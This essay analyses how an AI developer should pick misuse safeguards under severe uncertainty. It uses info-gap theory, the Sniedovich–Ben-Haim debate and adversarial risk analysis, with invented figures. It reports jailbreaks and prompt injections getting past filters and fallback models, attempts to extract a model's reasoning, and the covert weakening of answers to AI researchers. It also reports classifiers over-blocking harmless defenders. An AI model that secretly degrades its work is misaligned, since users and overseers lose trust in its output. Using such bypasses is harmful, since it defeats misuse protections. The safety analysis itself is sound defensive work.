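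The retrained biology classifier is harder to assess because Anthropic changed two things at once. It retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and it narrowed the safety margin. Anthropic reports that the retraining made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from those that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. The 85% reduction combines the effects of both changes. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful content, but its announcement gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

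The difference matters for robustness. If retraining cut the wide filter's false blocks by 85%, from 15,000 to 2,250 a month, and nothing else changed, its nominal loss would fall from 17,000 to 4,250, and its robustness at a critical loss of 25,000 would rise from 0.8 to about 2.1. Even if retraining also raised the estimated miss rate from 0.2% to nearly 1.5%, the nominal loss would be no higher than it was before retraining.

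But a filter that makes finer distinctions may be easier to fool. If retraining left the estimated miss rate at 0.2% but raised its scale from 1 percentage point to 4, the same as the narrow filter's, robustness at 25,000 would fall to about 0.5. Users would see far fewer blocks and the test results would look excellent, but the filter would tolerate less error than the one it replaced. Red teaming both classifiers for the same number of hours would reveal this.

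### Who bears the cost

When Vals AI counted refusals caused by Fable 5's safeguards as failures, the model's score on the company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on the graduate-level science questions fell by almost 38 points. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports that Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

Earlier classifiers had the same problem to a lesser degree. Sharma and colleagues found that false blocks increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two separate classifiers to the same average refusal rate, and the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

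A safety measure that affects very few requests can still provoke strong opposition. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic estimated this affected about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300 of the million requests in the invented example. But the people affected were AI researchers, who couldn't tell a weakened answer from a real one and so had no reason to switch to another tool. Within a day, the company apologized, said it had made the wrong trade-off and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

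In the invented example, the wide filter blocks 1.5% of harmless requests, but this average can conceal such a group. Suppose that biologists and security workers send 1% of harmless requests, or 10,000 a month, and that the filter blocks 60% of those requests. An average of 1.5% then means that it blocks only 0.9% of everyone else's harmless requests.

Suppose also that each block causes these professionals a loss of 5 units instead of 1, because they depend on the model for their work. The wide filter's nominal loss rises from 17,000 to 41,000. If the same share of the narrow filter's blocks falls on them, its nominal loss rises from 12,000 to 15,200. Choosing the wide filter then adds 25,800 to the nominal loss instead of 5,000. At a critical loss of 25,000, only the narrow filter has any robustness, about 0.25. A developer who uses the average loss per block could therefore choose the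 wrong filter even if every measured rate is correct.

Exceptions for professionals reduce this burden, but only for those who qualify. Anthropic's programme for life scientists had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, and paddo notes that it was open only to organizations in the United States. The equivalent programme for cybersecurity did not yet include Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic recommended an older model, Opus 5, for security work that Fable 5.1 would not do.

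### When a block makes people less safe

The loss formula counts every false block as an inconvenience to the user, even when answering the request would have prevented harm, for example by helping a security engineer patch a system.

In the example, the wide filter blocks 1,625 extra harmless requests for each extra misuse it prevents. If more than one in 1,625 of those requests would have prevented harm as great as a misuse, the wide filter reduces safety on the best estimate. If 1% of the extra requests are security work, the threshold is about one in 16 of the security requests. A blocked engineer may manage with another tool, so only the additional harm that the stronger model would have prevented counts. But one patch to a widely used program can protect thousands of organizations.

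Nobody appears to have measured this loss, but there is evidence that safeguards block defenders. Anthropic used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions in a sample of real cybersecurity traffic, then checked which ones its safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. According to paddo, people responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found in July that the safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

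A developer can recover some of the lost protection by looking at who benefits most from each kind of request. Fable 5.1 can search source code for vulnerabilities, which mostly helps defenders because attackers often don't have the code. It still refuses to search finished programs whose source code isn't available, since attackers use that technique more. Anthropic also offers its business customers a scanner that runs on Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches, so they can benefit from the less restricted model but can't instruct it directly.

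The fallback can introduce its own risk. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an AI system working for another person will follow them. In one set of tests on coding tasks that paddo takes from the system card, all the successful attacks came through the weaker model that took over after a block, and none through the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. In tests where the model operated a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks came through the weaker model. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the weaker model, because the safeguards sent it the most suspicious requests. Even so, a developer that uses a fallback to reduce the harm from false blocks should add the harm from such attacks to its loss, since the victims may be the same harmless users whose requests it diverted.

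## Whether robustness near the estimate says anything about distant hazards

With a critical loss of 25,000, switching from the narrow filter to the wide one costs 5,000 units a month on the best estimate and adds 0.475 of robustness. That robustness is a distance from the miss rates that testers measured using known attacks, but the company worries more about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has argued since 2006 that robustness near a poor estimate is no guide to what happens far from it, and that info-gap theory is therefore unsuitable for severe uncertainty.

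### The case against measuring from an estimate

The argument that Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, develops has four steps:

1. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate is poor and probably a long way from the truth. In a later restatement, *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022), it may be "just a wild guess".
2. Info-gap theory contains no probabilities, so an analyst who relies on it has no grounds for thinking that the truth lies near the estimate rather than somewhere else.
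3. To find an option's robustness, the analyst widens the range around the estimate until it includes a value at which the option breaks the requirement. The analyst then stops, and values further out have no effect on the answer.
4. Robustness therefore describes how an option performs around the estimate. It can't show how the option performs over the whole space of possible values.

Sniedovich proved the third step. In the invented example, the wide filter's robustness at a critical loss of 25,000 is 0.8, because the filter fails the requirement at any miss rate above 1%. The robustness would be 0.8 whether the highest possible miss rate were 2% or 100%. Sniedovich calls the part of the space that never enters the calculation "No Man's Land".

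The fourth step has less force in this example than it seems to. A higher miss rate always means a higher loss, so an analyst who finds that a filter first fails at 1% knows that it also fails at every higher rate. The step has more force when a larger hazard doesn't always mean a higher loss. Suppose a company expects 1,000 harmful attempts a month. Under measure A, it breaks its requirement once attempts pass 1,200, but meets it again above 1,300 because it calls in extra reviewers. Under measure B, it has no extra reviewers and breaks the requirement at anything above 1,500. B is more robust, because it tolerates 500 extra attempts and A tolerates only 200. But in a month with 10,000 attempts, A meets the requirement and B doesn't.

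Sniedovich's worked example shows how much the most robust choice depends on the estimate. An investor splits one unit of money between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10. If the investor estimates that the securities will be worth 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% into the first, which gives a robustness of 7.2. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, with a robustness of 14.1. Someone who regards both pairs of numbers as guesses has no reason to prefer either answer. Sniedovich adds that the tolerable errors fill only a small circle in an unlimited plane. This is a weaker point, because any circle is small compared with an unlimited plane, and most of that plane consists of values no security will ever have.

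Sniedovich accepts local analysis for small disturbances around a well-known value, but objects to its use in info-gap theory, where the value is poorly known and the disturbances may be large.

### A stability radius and a maximin model

Two formal results connect info-gap robustness with older ideas. The first concerns the stability radius, the distance from a system's normal state to the nearest state in which it becomes unstable. In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich quotes a 1957 work that gives a "radius of stability" beyond which external forces sweep stars away. He also quotes later works that apply the idea to how far an electrical network can be strained before it breaks down.

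This definition gives info-gap robustness if we count a miss rate as stable when the option meets its requirement at that rate, and measure distance in units of the option's scale. For example, at a critical loss of 25,000, the nearest miss rate at which the narrow filter fails its requirement is 1.3 percentage points from its estimate, or 0.325 of its scale, which equals its robustness.

The second result concerns maximin, Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The rule amounts to a game in which the decision maker picks an option and an imagined opponent, Nature, then picks the circumstances that are worst for it. In Sniedovich's version, the decision maker picks both an option *q* and a horizon *h*, and Nature may pick any value *u* in the set U(*h*). Written for losses, the payoff is

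f(*q*, *h*, *u*) = *h* if L(*q*, *u*) ≤ *C*, and 0 otherwise

If U(*h*) contains even one value that breaks the requirement, Nature picks it and the payoff is 0. If it contains none, the payoff is *h*. The decision maker therefore does best by raising *h* as far as possible without letting in a failure, and that horizon is the robustness:

max over *h* of [ min of f(*q*, *h*, *u*) over all *u* in U(*h*) ] = ĥ(*q*, *C*)

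Maximizing over *q* as well gives the most robust option. With the narrow filter and a critical loss of 25,000, a horizon of 0.3 has a value of 0.3 because the worst loss, 24,000, is below the critical loss. A horizon of 0.4 has a value of zero because the worst loss, 28,000, exceeds it. The highest value the decision maker can achieve is 0.325.

The derivation refutes the claim in Ben-Haim's 2006 book that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Some people who use the theory have since connected it with maximin themselves. Wintle and colleagues wrote in 2011 that it "generalizes the maximin strategy", as quoted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. A developer loses nothing by using an old tool, and Sniedovich stresses that the flaw is the reliance on one estimate and its neighbourhood, not the use of maximin.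 The connection with the stability radius is more worrying, because people use that measure for small disturbances, and a jailbreak that raises a miss rate from 1% to 50% is not small.

### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim answers that an analyst often can't identify a meaningful worst case. As he explains in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), a min-max analysis (maximin applied to losses) requires someone to specify the worst case. An info-gap analysis doesn't, which is an advantage for a developer because the only certain ceiling on a miss rate is 100%, and a company that planned for that would never release a model.

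However, the reply doesn't refute the maximin derivation, which requires a worst value only within each range, not an overall worst case. It also doesn't answer the objection that the analysis is local. In a 2007 passage that *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes, Ben-Haim denied that the analysis is local, on the grounds that the ranges usually expand without limit. The ranges do usually expand that way, but the analyst stops at the first failure, so larger ranges don't affect the result.

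Another defence is that the requirement matters more than the worst outcome. Ben-Haim (2011) concedes in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* that an outside observer can describe any robust-satisficing choice as a min-max choice by picking a suitable horizon, and vice versa. But a decision maker using min-max has to specify how large the errors might be, while a robust satisficer has to specify what result they need. Ben-Haim recommends robust satisficing to people who are more confident about their needs than about the possible errors.

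The developer's requirement is much less definite than that of a foraging animal, which starves below a certain number of calories. The developer could defend any critical loss from 12,000 to just under 60,000, and the most robust option changes twice within that range. So it isn't clear that the developer knows its requirement any better than it knows how large its errors could be.

The last defence is that the estimate, however poor, is the best information available. *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (Ben-Haim, 2011) borrows John Locke's image of a man who has legs but sits still and perishes because he has no wings. Ben-Haim accepts that people who lack probabilities may be wrong more often, but sees no reason for them not to use the information they have. He also rejects the common suspicion that anyone who prefers the more robust option must be assuming that all errors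 are equally likely. That belief would justify the preference, but so would infinitely many other beliefs about probability. If the decision maker holds none of them, Ben-Haim appeals to common sense, and grants that this is "an intuitive rather than a deductive argument".

*Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, a page on Sniedovich's website, dismisses the appeal to the best available estimate as an excuse. It argues that poor inputs give poor results, and that a bad estimate is still bad even if nobody has a better one. Sniedovich's 2007 paper argues that the neighbourhood of an estimate doesn't matter under severe uncertainty, because if the estimate were good enough for its neighbourhood to matter, the uncertainty wouldn't be severe.

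The dilemma leaves out the case in between, where developers usually are. A developer's estimate of a 1% miss rate isn't a guess, because testers measured it, but nobody can say how far it will hold. Some evidence also suggests that such estimates tend to be fairly close to the truth. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, for instance, were usually within a factor of five. So for a familiar kind of misuse, the second step of Sniedovich's argument is probably false.

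But a developer who defends the estimate in this way relies on a judgment about likelihood, which info-gap theory is supposed to do without. Hayes, Barry and colleagues object to this in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (2013). According to the extracts in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013), they find that users of the theory invoke plausibility "in an ad hoc manner" that is incompatible with its core premise. They ask future users to give logical arguments for why the method should yield insight in their situation, instead of just claiming that it handles severe and unbounded uncertainty.

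A developer can meet that demand for some hazards by showing how far off its estimates of familiar misuse were in past releases and comparing those errors with the robustness it has calculated. Ben-Haim allows for this in his 2012 article, where he says that confidence extends over a wide domain only if robustness is large. By that standard, the wide filter does poorly at a critical loss of 25,000, where it couldn't withstand the company's own red team.

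The philosopher Jan Sprenger takes a position between the two camps. In *Environmental Risk Analysis* (2012), he describes info-gap analysis as a sensitivity analysis around the initial estimate. He says it lets people start from their best scientific model, builds robustness into the decision and improves on simply maximizing expected utility, but is "clearly inadequate" if the estimate is grossly mistaken. In an earlier draft, quoted at length in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, he adds that how an analyst measures distance can affect the result, and he leaves it to scientists to decide in each case whether they can answer these objections. Sniedovich thinks this is naive, because experienced users have recommended the theory even for "unknown unknowns".

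### When robustness can stand in for probability

Ben-Haim has a stronger argument than the appeal to common sense. Under certain conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement, and a decision maker can know this without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim calls this the proxy property. He published the theorem in a journal as *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) and still taught the property in his lecture *The Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2024).

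The simplest version applies when the loss depends on a single uncertain quantity and either always rises or always falls as that quantity increases. It also requires that neither the uncertainty sets nor the true probabilities depend on the option chosen. Each option then succeeds up to some threshold, and the more robust option has the more distant threshold. The more robust option is therefore at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

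One of Ben-Haim's examples is an animal that has one day to forage. Its current patch yields 1 unit of energy a day, and another patch yields an estimated 1.1 but could be much worse. Suppose the animal needs 0.95 units to survive. If it stays for a tenth of the day before moving, it survives as long as the new patch yields at least 0.94. If it stays for four tenths, 0.92 is enough. Staying longer is therefore safer whatever the odds on the new patch, but it brings in less energy if the estimate is right.

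The developer's problem has this form if one shared deviation affects every option. Suppose attackers are more skilful than the testers, which raises every miss rate by the same multiple, *z*, of its scale. At a critical loss of 25,000, the narrow filter meets the requirement if *z* is at most 0.325, and the wide filter does if *z* is at most 0.8. The wide filter is therefore at least as likely to succeed. For example, if *z* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the narrow filter has a 16% chance of success and the wide one has a 40% chance.

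A shared deviation doesn't change the order of the options, which also answers much of the locality objection. If the company's initial estimates were all too low by one unit of scale, correcting them would reduce each option's robustness by 1, to a minimum of zero.

The result can fail if each option has its own deviation with its own distribution. Suppose the narrow filter's deviation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, and the wide filter's anywhere between 0 and 2. The narrow filter then has an 81% chance of meeting the requirement and the wide filter a 40% chance, although the wide filter is still more than twice as robust. In this case the company has misjudged the scales, because the narrow filter was much sturdier than its scale of 4 percentage points implied.

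Separate deviations do no harm if they have the same distribution once the analyst has divided each by its scale. Another of Ben-Haim's theorems covers such cases. The developer doesn't need to know the distribution, but it does need scales that make it the same for every option. Choosing the scales is therefore partly a judgment about probability, even if nobody writes down a probability.

Ben-Haim acknowledges that the conditions may not hold, and reports that Lior Davidovitch found, in a 2009 Technion thesis, that they have to be very strict. He suggests that animals and firms could arrive at suitable uncertainty models by trial and error, because competition removes those with bad ones. A developer can't learn about catastrophic misuse this way, because it has only a few releases to learn from and other people would bear the harm from its mistakes.

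### Starting from several estimates

A developer can test how much its choice depends on the estimate by repeating the analysis with other estimates. Sniedovich considers this crucial when uncertainty is severe. The table changes only the estimated miss rates and keeps the scales fixed.

| Starting point | Miss rates (narrow, wide, vetted) | Most robust at 25,000 | Narrow filter at 50,000 | Wide filter at 50,000 | Vetted access at 50,000 |
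|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's tests | 1%, 0.2%, 0.05% | Wide filter (0.8) | 0.95 | 3.3 | 4.75 |
| Miss rates after red teaming | 5%, 1.2%, 0.25% | None | 0 | 2.3 | 3.75 |
| Attackers disguise a subject as easily as they reword a request | 1%, 1%, 0.05% | Narrow filter (0.325) | 0.95 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| A jailbreak gets past both filters half the time | 50%, 50%, 0.05% | None | 0 | 0 | 4.75 |

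At a critical loss of 50,000, vetted access ranks first under all four starting estimates, so the company can choose it without settling which estimate is right. At 25,000, the answer is the wide filter, the narrow filter or nothing at all, depending on the estimate. A company that insists on 25,000 should say which estimate it started from if it describes the wide filter as robust.

There should be several starting points, of different kinds. Sprenger, drawing on climate science, proposes treating a hazard as negligible only when models with different structures agree that it is. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide was very unlikely to cause less than 1.5°C of warming. Sprenger has more confidence in this conclusion because structurally different models all supported it. A developer could compare its request-by-request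 model of misuse with one that estimates how many groups want to do a certain kind of harm, what they lack and whether the language model supplies it. If both models favour the same safety measure, an error in either one matters less.

### A hazard class that nobody listed

All four starting points in the table still concern the hazards on the company's list. Suppose a new class of misuse appears after release, such as a kind of fraud that nobody had considered. People attempt it 100 times a month, and each success causes a loss of 1,000 units, like any other misuse in the example. Both filters miss every attempt, because they screen only for listed subjects. Vetted access lets 5 through, because most of the people who would try it can't get an account.

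| Option | Nominal loss without the new class | Loss with the new class | Robustness calculated for a critical loss of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 12,000 | 112,000 | 0.95 |
| Wide filter | 17,000 | 117,000 | 3.3 |
| Vetted access | 40,500 | 45,500 | 4.75 |
| Withhold the model | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

The robustness figures are the same as before because the calculation contains no term for the new class. The company may have believed the wide filter could keep its loss below 50,000 even if the miss rate were 3.3 percentage points higher than estimated. The actual loss is more than twice that limit, even though the miss rate for every listed hazard is exactly as estimated.

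A much smaller class would still change which option has the lowest loss. With *n* new attempts a month, the loss is 12,000 + 1,000*n* for the narrow filter and 40,500 + 50*n* for vetted access. The two are equal at 30 attempts, or 3% of the harmful attempts the company already expects. The assumption that vetted access stops 95 of every 100 attempts matters less. With 100 new attempts a month, vetted access would still have a lower loss than the narrow filter if it let 71 of them through, but it would have a higher loss than withholding the model if it let through more than 19.

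Minimizing expected loss has the same fault. A company that did so over the same list would have chosen the narrow filter and lost 112,000 units instead of 12,000. The danger specific to info-gap theory is that its unlimited horizon can make the analysis seem to have covered such surprises.

Part of the original comparison still holds. The new class adds 100,000 units to the loss under either filter, so the narrow filter's loss is still 5,000 units lower on the best estimate, and the wide filter still tolerates errors in its miss rate better. Leaving out a hazard distorts the comparison only between measures that differ in how well they deal with it.

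Vetted access is the most robust option at 50,000 and also does best against the new class. Its scale is small because lying about one's identity takes more effort than rewording a request, and that is as true for a fraudster as for someone who wants to break into a network. The wide filter is robust because it blocks a whole subject, which helps against new ways of asking about that subject but not against fraud. Robustness near the estimate is therefore evidence about a distant hazard only if whatever makes the option robust would also work against that hazard. The developer has to argue this separately for each measure, because measures can have the same robustness figure for different reasons.

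### Searching far from the estimates

In *Review 2-2022*, Sniedovich asks analysts to examine the entire space of possibilities, or a sample large enough to represent it. A computer can do this almost instantly for miss rates by calculating the loss at every rate from zero to 100%. Doing the same for hazard classes is much harder because nobody has a list of them to sample from.

The company can still look for failures without starting from its own list. It can ask people who deal with other kinds of harm, such as fraud investigators, what they would try to do with the model, and check which safety measures would stop them. It can also have reviewers read a random sample of the requests its filters let through, looking for any kind of harm, not only the listed subjects.

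What such a review can find depends on the size of its sample. The new class in the example makes up about one request in 10,000. Reviewers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case if they read 10,000 random requests, and a 95% chance if they read 30,000. They would need to read about 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a class with only 30 attempts a month, the level at which the narrow filter and vetted access do equally well. These figures assume that the reviewers recognize the harm. They may not recognize a convincing letter from a bank as harmful if they don't know that the sender isn't the bank.

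Before release, the company has no traffic from the new model and would have to use conversations with an older one. Those conversations might show that people had already tried a certain kind of fraud, but not what people will try only once a model is good enough to help.

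## When attackers adapt to the measure

The errors considered so far in the developer's estimates may be large, but nobody plans them. Attackers do plan, and they can see how a safety measure behaves before deciding how hard to work against it. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains that a defender whose adversary can observe its actions has to condition the probability of each event on those actions. The filter's miss rate also depends partly on how attackers respond to the filter.

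This makes robustness figures harder to compare. At a critical loss of 25,000, the wide filter has a robustness of 0.8 and the narrow filter 0.325, so the wide filter is safer if the same *h* could occur under either. But if attackers would push *h* to 0.9 under the wide filter and only to 0.3 under the narrow one, only the narrow filter meets the requirement. Ben-Haim's theorem that the more robust option is also more likely to succeed doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the uncertainty doesn't depend on the option chosen.

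### The developer moves first

This is a two-move game in which the developer picks a measure *q*, and attackers then test it and decide how far to push it. If *h*\*(*q*) is the horizon they reach, the developer should compare measures by their loss at that horizon, L(*q*, *h*\*(*q*)), instead of using the same horizon for every measure.

If attackers push the narrow filter to *h* = 0.3, its miss rate is 2.2% and its loss is 24,000. The wide filter has the same loss at *h* = 0.7, where its miss rate is 0.9%, so it no longer has an advantage if attackers can push it that far and their goals give them reason to.

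Suppose that pushing either filter twice as far takes four times the effort. Attackers who want profit stop when further effort would no longer increase it. A small increase in *h* lets four times as many extra requests through the narrow filter as through the wide one, because the narrow filter's scale is 4 percentage points and the wide filter's is 1. These attackers therefore push the narrow filter four times as far. If they stop at 0.3 with the narrow filter, they stop at 0.075 with the wide one.

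A group that needs a certain number of answers keeps trying until it gets them. If it needs 22 successes in 1,000 attempts, it pushes the narrow filter to 0.3 and the wide one to 2.0. Both filters then allow the same amount of misuse, but the wide one blocks 13,000 more harmless requests.

| Attackers | Narrow filter pushed to | Loss | Wide filter pushed to | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when effort no longer pays | 0.3 | 24,000 | 0.075 | 17,750 |
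| Push the wide filter until the losses are equal | 0.3 | 24,000 | 0.7 | 24,000 |
| Continue until 2.2% of attempts succeed | 0.3 | 24,000 | 2.0 | 37,000 |

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's choice

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) calls this a sequential defend-attack game. The standard solution requires the defender to know the attacker's goals and beliefs, which attackers have good reason to hide. Adversarial risk analysis replaces that knowledge with probabilities. The analyst draws many possible combinations of goals and beliefs, works out the attacker's best response to a given defence under each, and counts how often each attack is the best response. These counts give a probability for every attack given the defence, which the analyst can use to calculate expected losses.

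Let *p* be the probability that the attackers are the profit-seeking kind. The developer's expected loss with the wide filter is 17,750*p* + 37,000(1 − *p*), which is below the narrow filter's 24,000 if *p* is more than about 68%.

Banks and colleagues concede that the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part to obtain. Brown and Cox (2011) warn in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even well-calibrated experts may assign probabilities that differ from those attackers eventually act on, because attackers research their options first.

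In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, Ben-Haim (2018) argues that an adversary's deception and innovation make predictions unreliable, and recommends robust satisficing instead. One of his examples is the Tet offensive of 1968. American analysts misread extensive military preparations because they believed that North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces would not attack during a sacred holiday. Changing that one belief would have changed the whole assessment. The example supports asking which beliefs a decision depends on, but it also shows why distance from an estimate gives little protection against an opponent, who can look for the small change that does the most damage.

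A developer can combine the two approaches. If it puts *p* at 80%, it can see that its choice of the wide filter would stay the same even if that estimate were wrong by up to about 12 percentage points. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* also combines them by applying robust optimization to a model of how many steps ahead each side thinks.

### Info-gap studies of inspections

The closest published info-gap work is *Inspections to Avert Terrorism* (Moffitt, Stranlund and Field, 2005), a study of how many shipping containers to inspect for a weapon when nobody knows the probability of an attack. More inspections always lower the risk that an attack succeeds, but they don't always increase robustness once the analyst counts their cost. Likewise, in the invented example, switching to the stricter filter reduces robustness at a critical loss of 18,000.

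According to *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, the 2005 paper departs from standard info-gap theory by measuring robustness as the size of the largest set of outcomes that meet the requirement, wherever they lie. This definition avoids the objection that robustness is local, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can choose the outcome, because a safety measure that works in 99 out of 100 cases still fails if the attacker can choose the remaining case.

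Stranlund and Field (2006), in *On the Production of Homeland Security Under True Uncertainty*, give a model simple enough to show what adaptation changes. An attack comes through one of *N* routes with unknown probability *p*. The defender protects *n* of them, chosen at random, and an attack on a protected route always fails. If a successful attack causes a loss *D*, the expected loss is

*p* × *D* × (*N* − *n*)/*N*

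and robustness is the largest *p* at which this stays within the critical value *C*:

robustness = *C* × *N* ÷ (*D* × (*N* − *n*))

With 100 routes, a loss of 1,000 and a critical value of 100, protecting 50 routes gives a robustness of 20%, and protecting 75 gives 40%. These figures apply only if the attacker has no preference among the routes. Unless the defender protects every route, an attacker who can see which ones are protected will take another. The expected loss is then *p* × *D*, and robustness falls to 10%, the same as with no protection.

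The model also leaves out deterrence, since the probability of an attack doesn't depend on the defence. *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* uses game theory to include it, and finds that the defender probably has to inspect every container unless it can retaliate severely. A developer can close accounts and inform the authorities, but closing an account does little to deter an attacker who can easily open another.

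Info-gap inspection models fit better where the hazard doesn't respond to inspection. *Robust Inspection for Invasive Species with a Limited Budget* (Moffitt, Stranlund and colleagues, 2006) applies the approach to pests, which don't seek out the ports with the fewest inspectors.

### Measuring the horizon in effort

A developer could keep the info-gap method but measure the horizon by attackers' effort. The set for an effort *e* would contain every miss rate that attackers could cause with at most that effort. The sets are nested, because anyone with 100 hours can do whatever takes 10. Robustness would be the largest effort that can't push the loss above the critical value. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) also lets the attacker's choice be an amount of effort.

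In the example, a horizon of 1 can represent what a red team achieves when it spends the same amount of time attacking each measure. If that time is 100 hours, and the horizon *h* doubles when effort quadruples, then *h* = 0.1 × √*e*, where *e* is effort in hours.

| Critical loss | Narrow filter | Wide filter | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 11 hours | 64 hours | 0 |
| 50,000 | 90 hours | 1,090 hours | 2,260 hours |

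The ranking is unchanged, but the figures are easier to compare with what is known about attackers. Attackers need 9 hours to push the narrow filter to 0.3 and 49 hours to push the wide one to 0.7. The wide filter therefore loses its advantage only if attackers respond to it by spending more than five times as long. The group that keeps going until 2.2% of its attempts succeed would need 400 hours. A developer may find it quite plausible that a state would spend that long, but implausible that petty criminals would.

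Attackers' effort can be measured in hours, queries or money, but each unit has a weakness. An expert achieves more in an hour than a beginner does. The developer can count and limit queries, but attackers can automate them and spread them over many accounts. Money covers labour, accounts and computing, but what it buys changes as AI gets cheaper.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on people who misused its Claude models, gives real examples of attackers adapting. Russian spies had AI agents monitor whether security products detected their malicious software and rebuild it until none did. A competing AI laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would extract the model's private reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger operation. The first attacker to find a technique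 therefore does most of the work, and others can copy it with very little effort. When a technique spreads, the relevant effort is that of the most persistent attacker rather than the typical one.

### What a red team can establish

If a red team breaks the requirement after 49 hours, the developer knows that 49 hours can be enough. A failed attempt gives only a lower bound on the effort that particular team would need. A team that fails after 100 hours could have needed 101 or 10,000, and another team with a better idea might need 5.

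Even the lower bound is weaker than it looks. If successful attacks are found at a constant average rate, that rate could still be as high as 3.7 per 1,000 hours, or one every 271 hours, after 1,000 hours without one. This uses the same 95% limit as the miss rates. At that rate, attackers who together spend 10,000 hours could expect to find about 37. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because attackers learn from their failures. A reported bypass led to Fable 5's suspension within weeks of its launch, although a bug bounty of about 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak.

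Red teams are more useful for comparing measures and for showing how quickly each one weakens. Testers could record the miss rate after 10, 30 and 100 hours, instead of only at the end, to test the assumption that *h* doubles when effort quadruples. Every figure in the table for more than 100 hours depends on that assumption holding beyond the exercise.

Testers also have to adapt as attackers do. In one Iranian case, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent once the user changed approach. A test with only openly malicious requests would have measured only the miss rate before the user adapted. Exercises also need to be long enough. One researcher in the same report exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so 100 hours may be too short.

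### When nobody can tell which requests are harmful

A red team knows that its own requests are meant to be harmful, but a company may not be able to tell whether a request in real traffic was meant to be harmful, even after an investigation.

Anthropic describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could also help a weapons programme. It doesn't assert that they intended harm. In one case, a customer of an unauthorized reseller used Claude to draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. The classifiers allowed the request. In two other cases, involving venoms and toxins, the classifiers allowed most of the work by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known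 weapons.

These were the most notable cases the company had found, so they don't show how common such research is. A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) also point out in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that intent is hard to determine when sophisticated users can hide their motives.

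Researchers may hide their motives, but they may also not know what their work is for, in which case even a perfect test of honesty would clear them. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive.

This uncertainty affects the loss formula before anyone measures a miss rate. In the invented example, suppose 2,000 of the million supposedly harmless requests are ambiguous, and the narrow filter allows them all while the wide filter blocks them all. If just 5 of them contribute to harm as serious as any other misuse, the narrow filter's nominal loss rises to 17,000 and the wide filter's falls to 16,995, so choosing the wide filter for its robustness no longer means accepting a higher nominal loss. Widening the range of miss rates for requests already labelled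 harmful doesn't account for this error. The developer has to treat the number of wrongly labelled requests as a separate uncertain quantity, and testing on more requests labelled the same way won't reduce that uncertainty.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in such areas, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting adds information that a request lacks, such as who employs the user. But it would have to assess the institution as well as the person, because a scientist at a state laboratory may have excellent credentials and a harmless purpose while the state has a different purpose. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* argues that such risks are no reason to stop dual-use research, though they make safeguards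 and monitoring essential. It describes Anthropic's detection and disruption of the cases as encouraging. That is reasonable, but a report of detected cases can't show how many went undetected.

### Attackers who move to another model

An attacker who can't get past a filter may use another company's model. One platform in Anthropic's report served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer built a system that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days.

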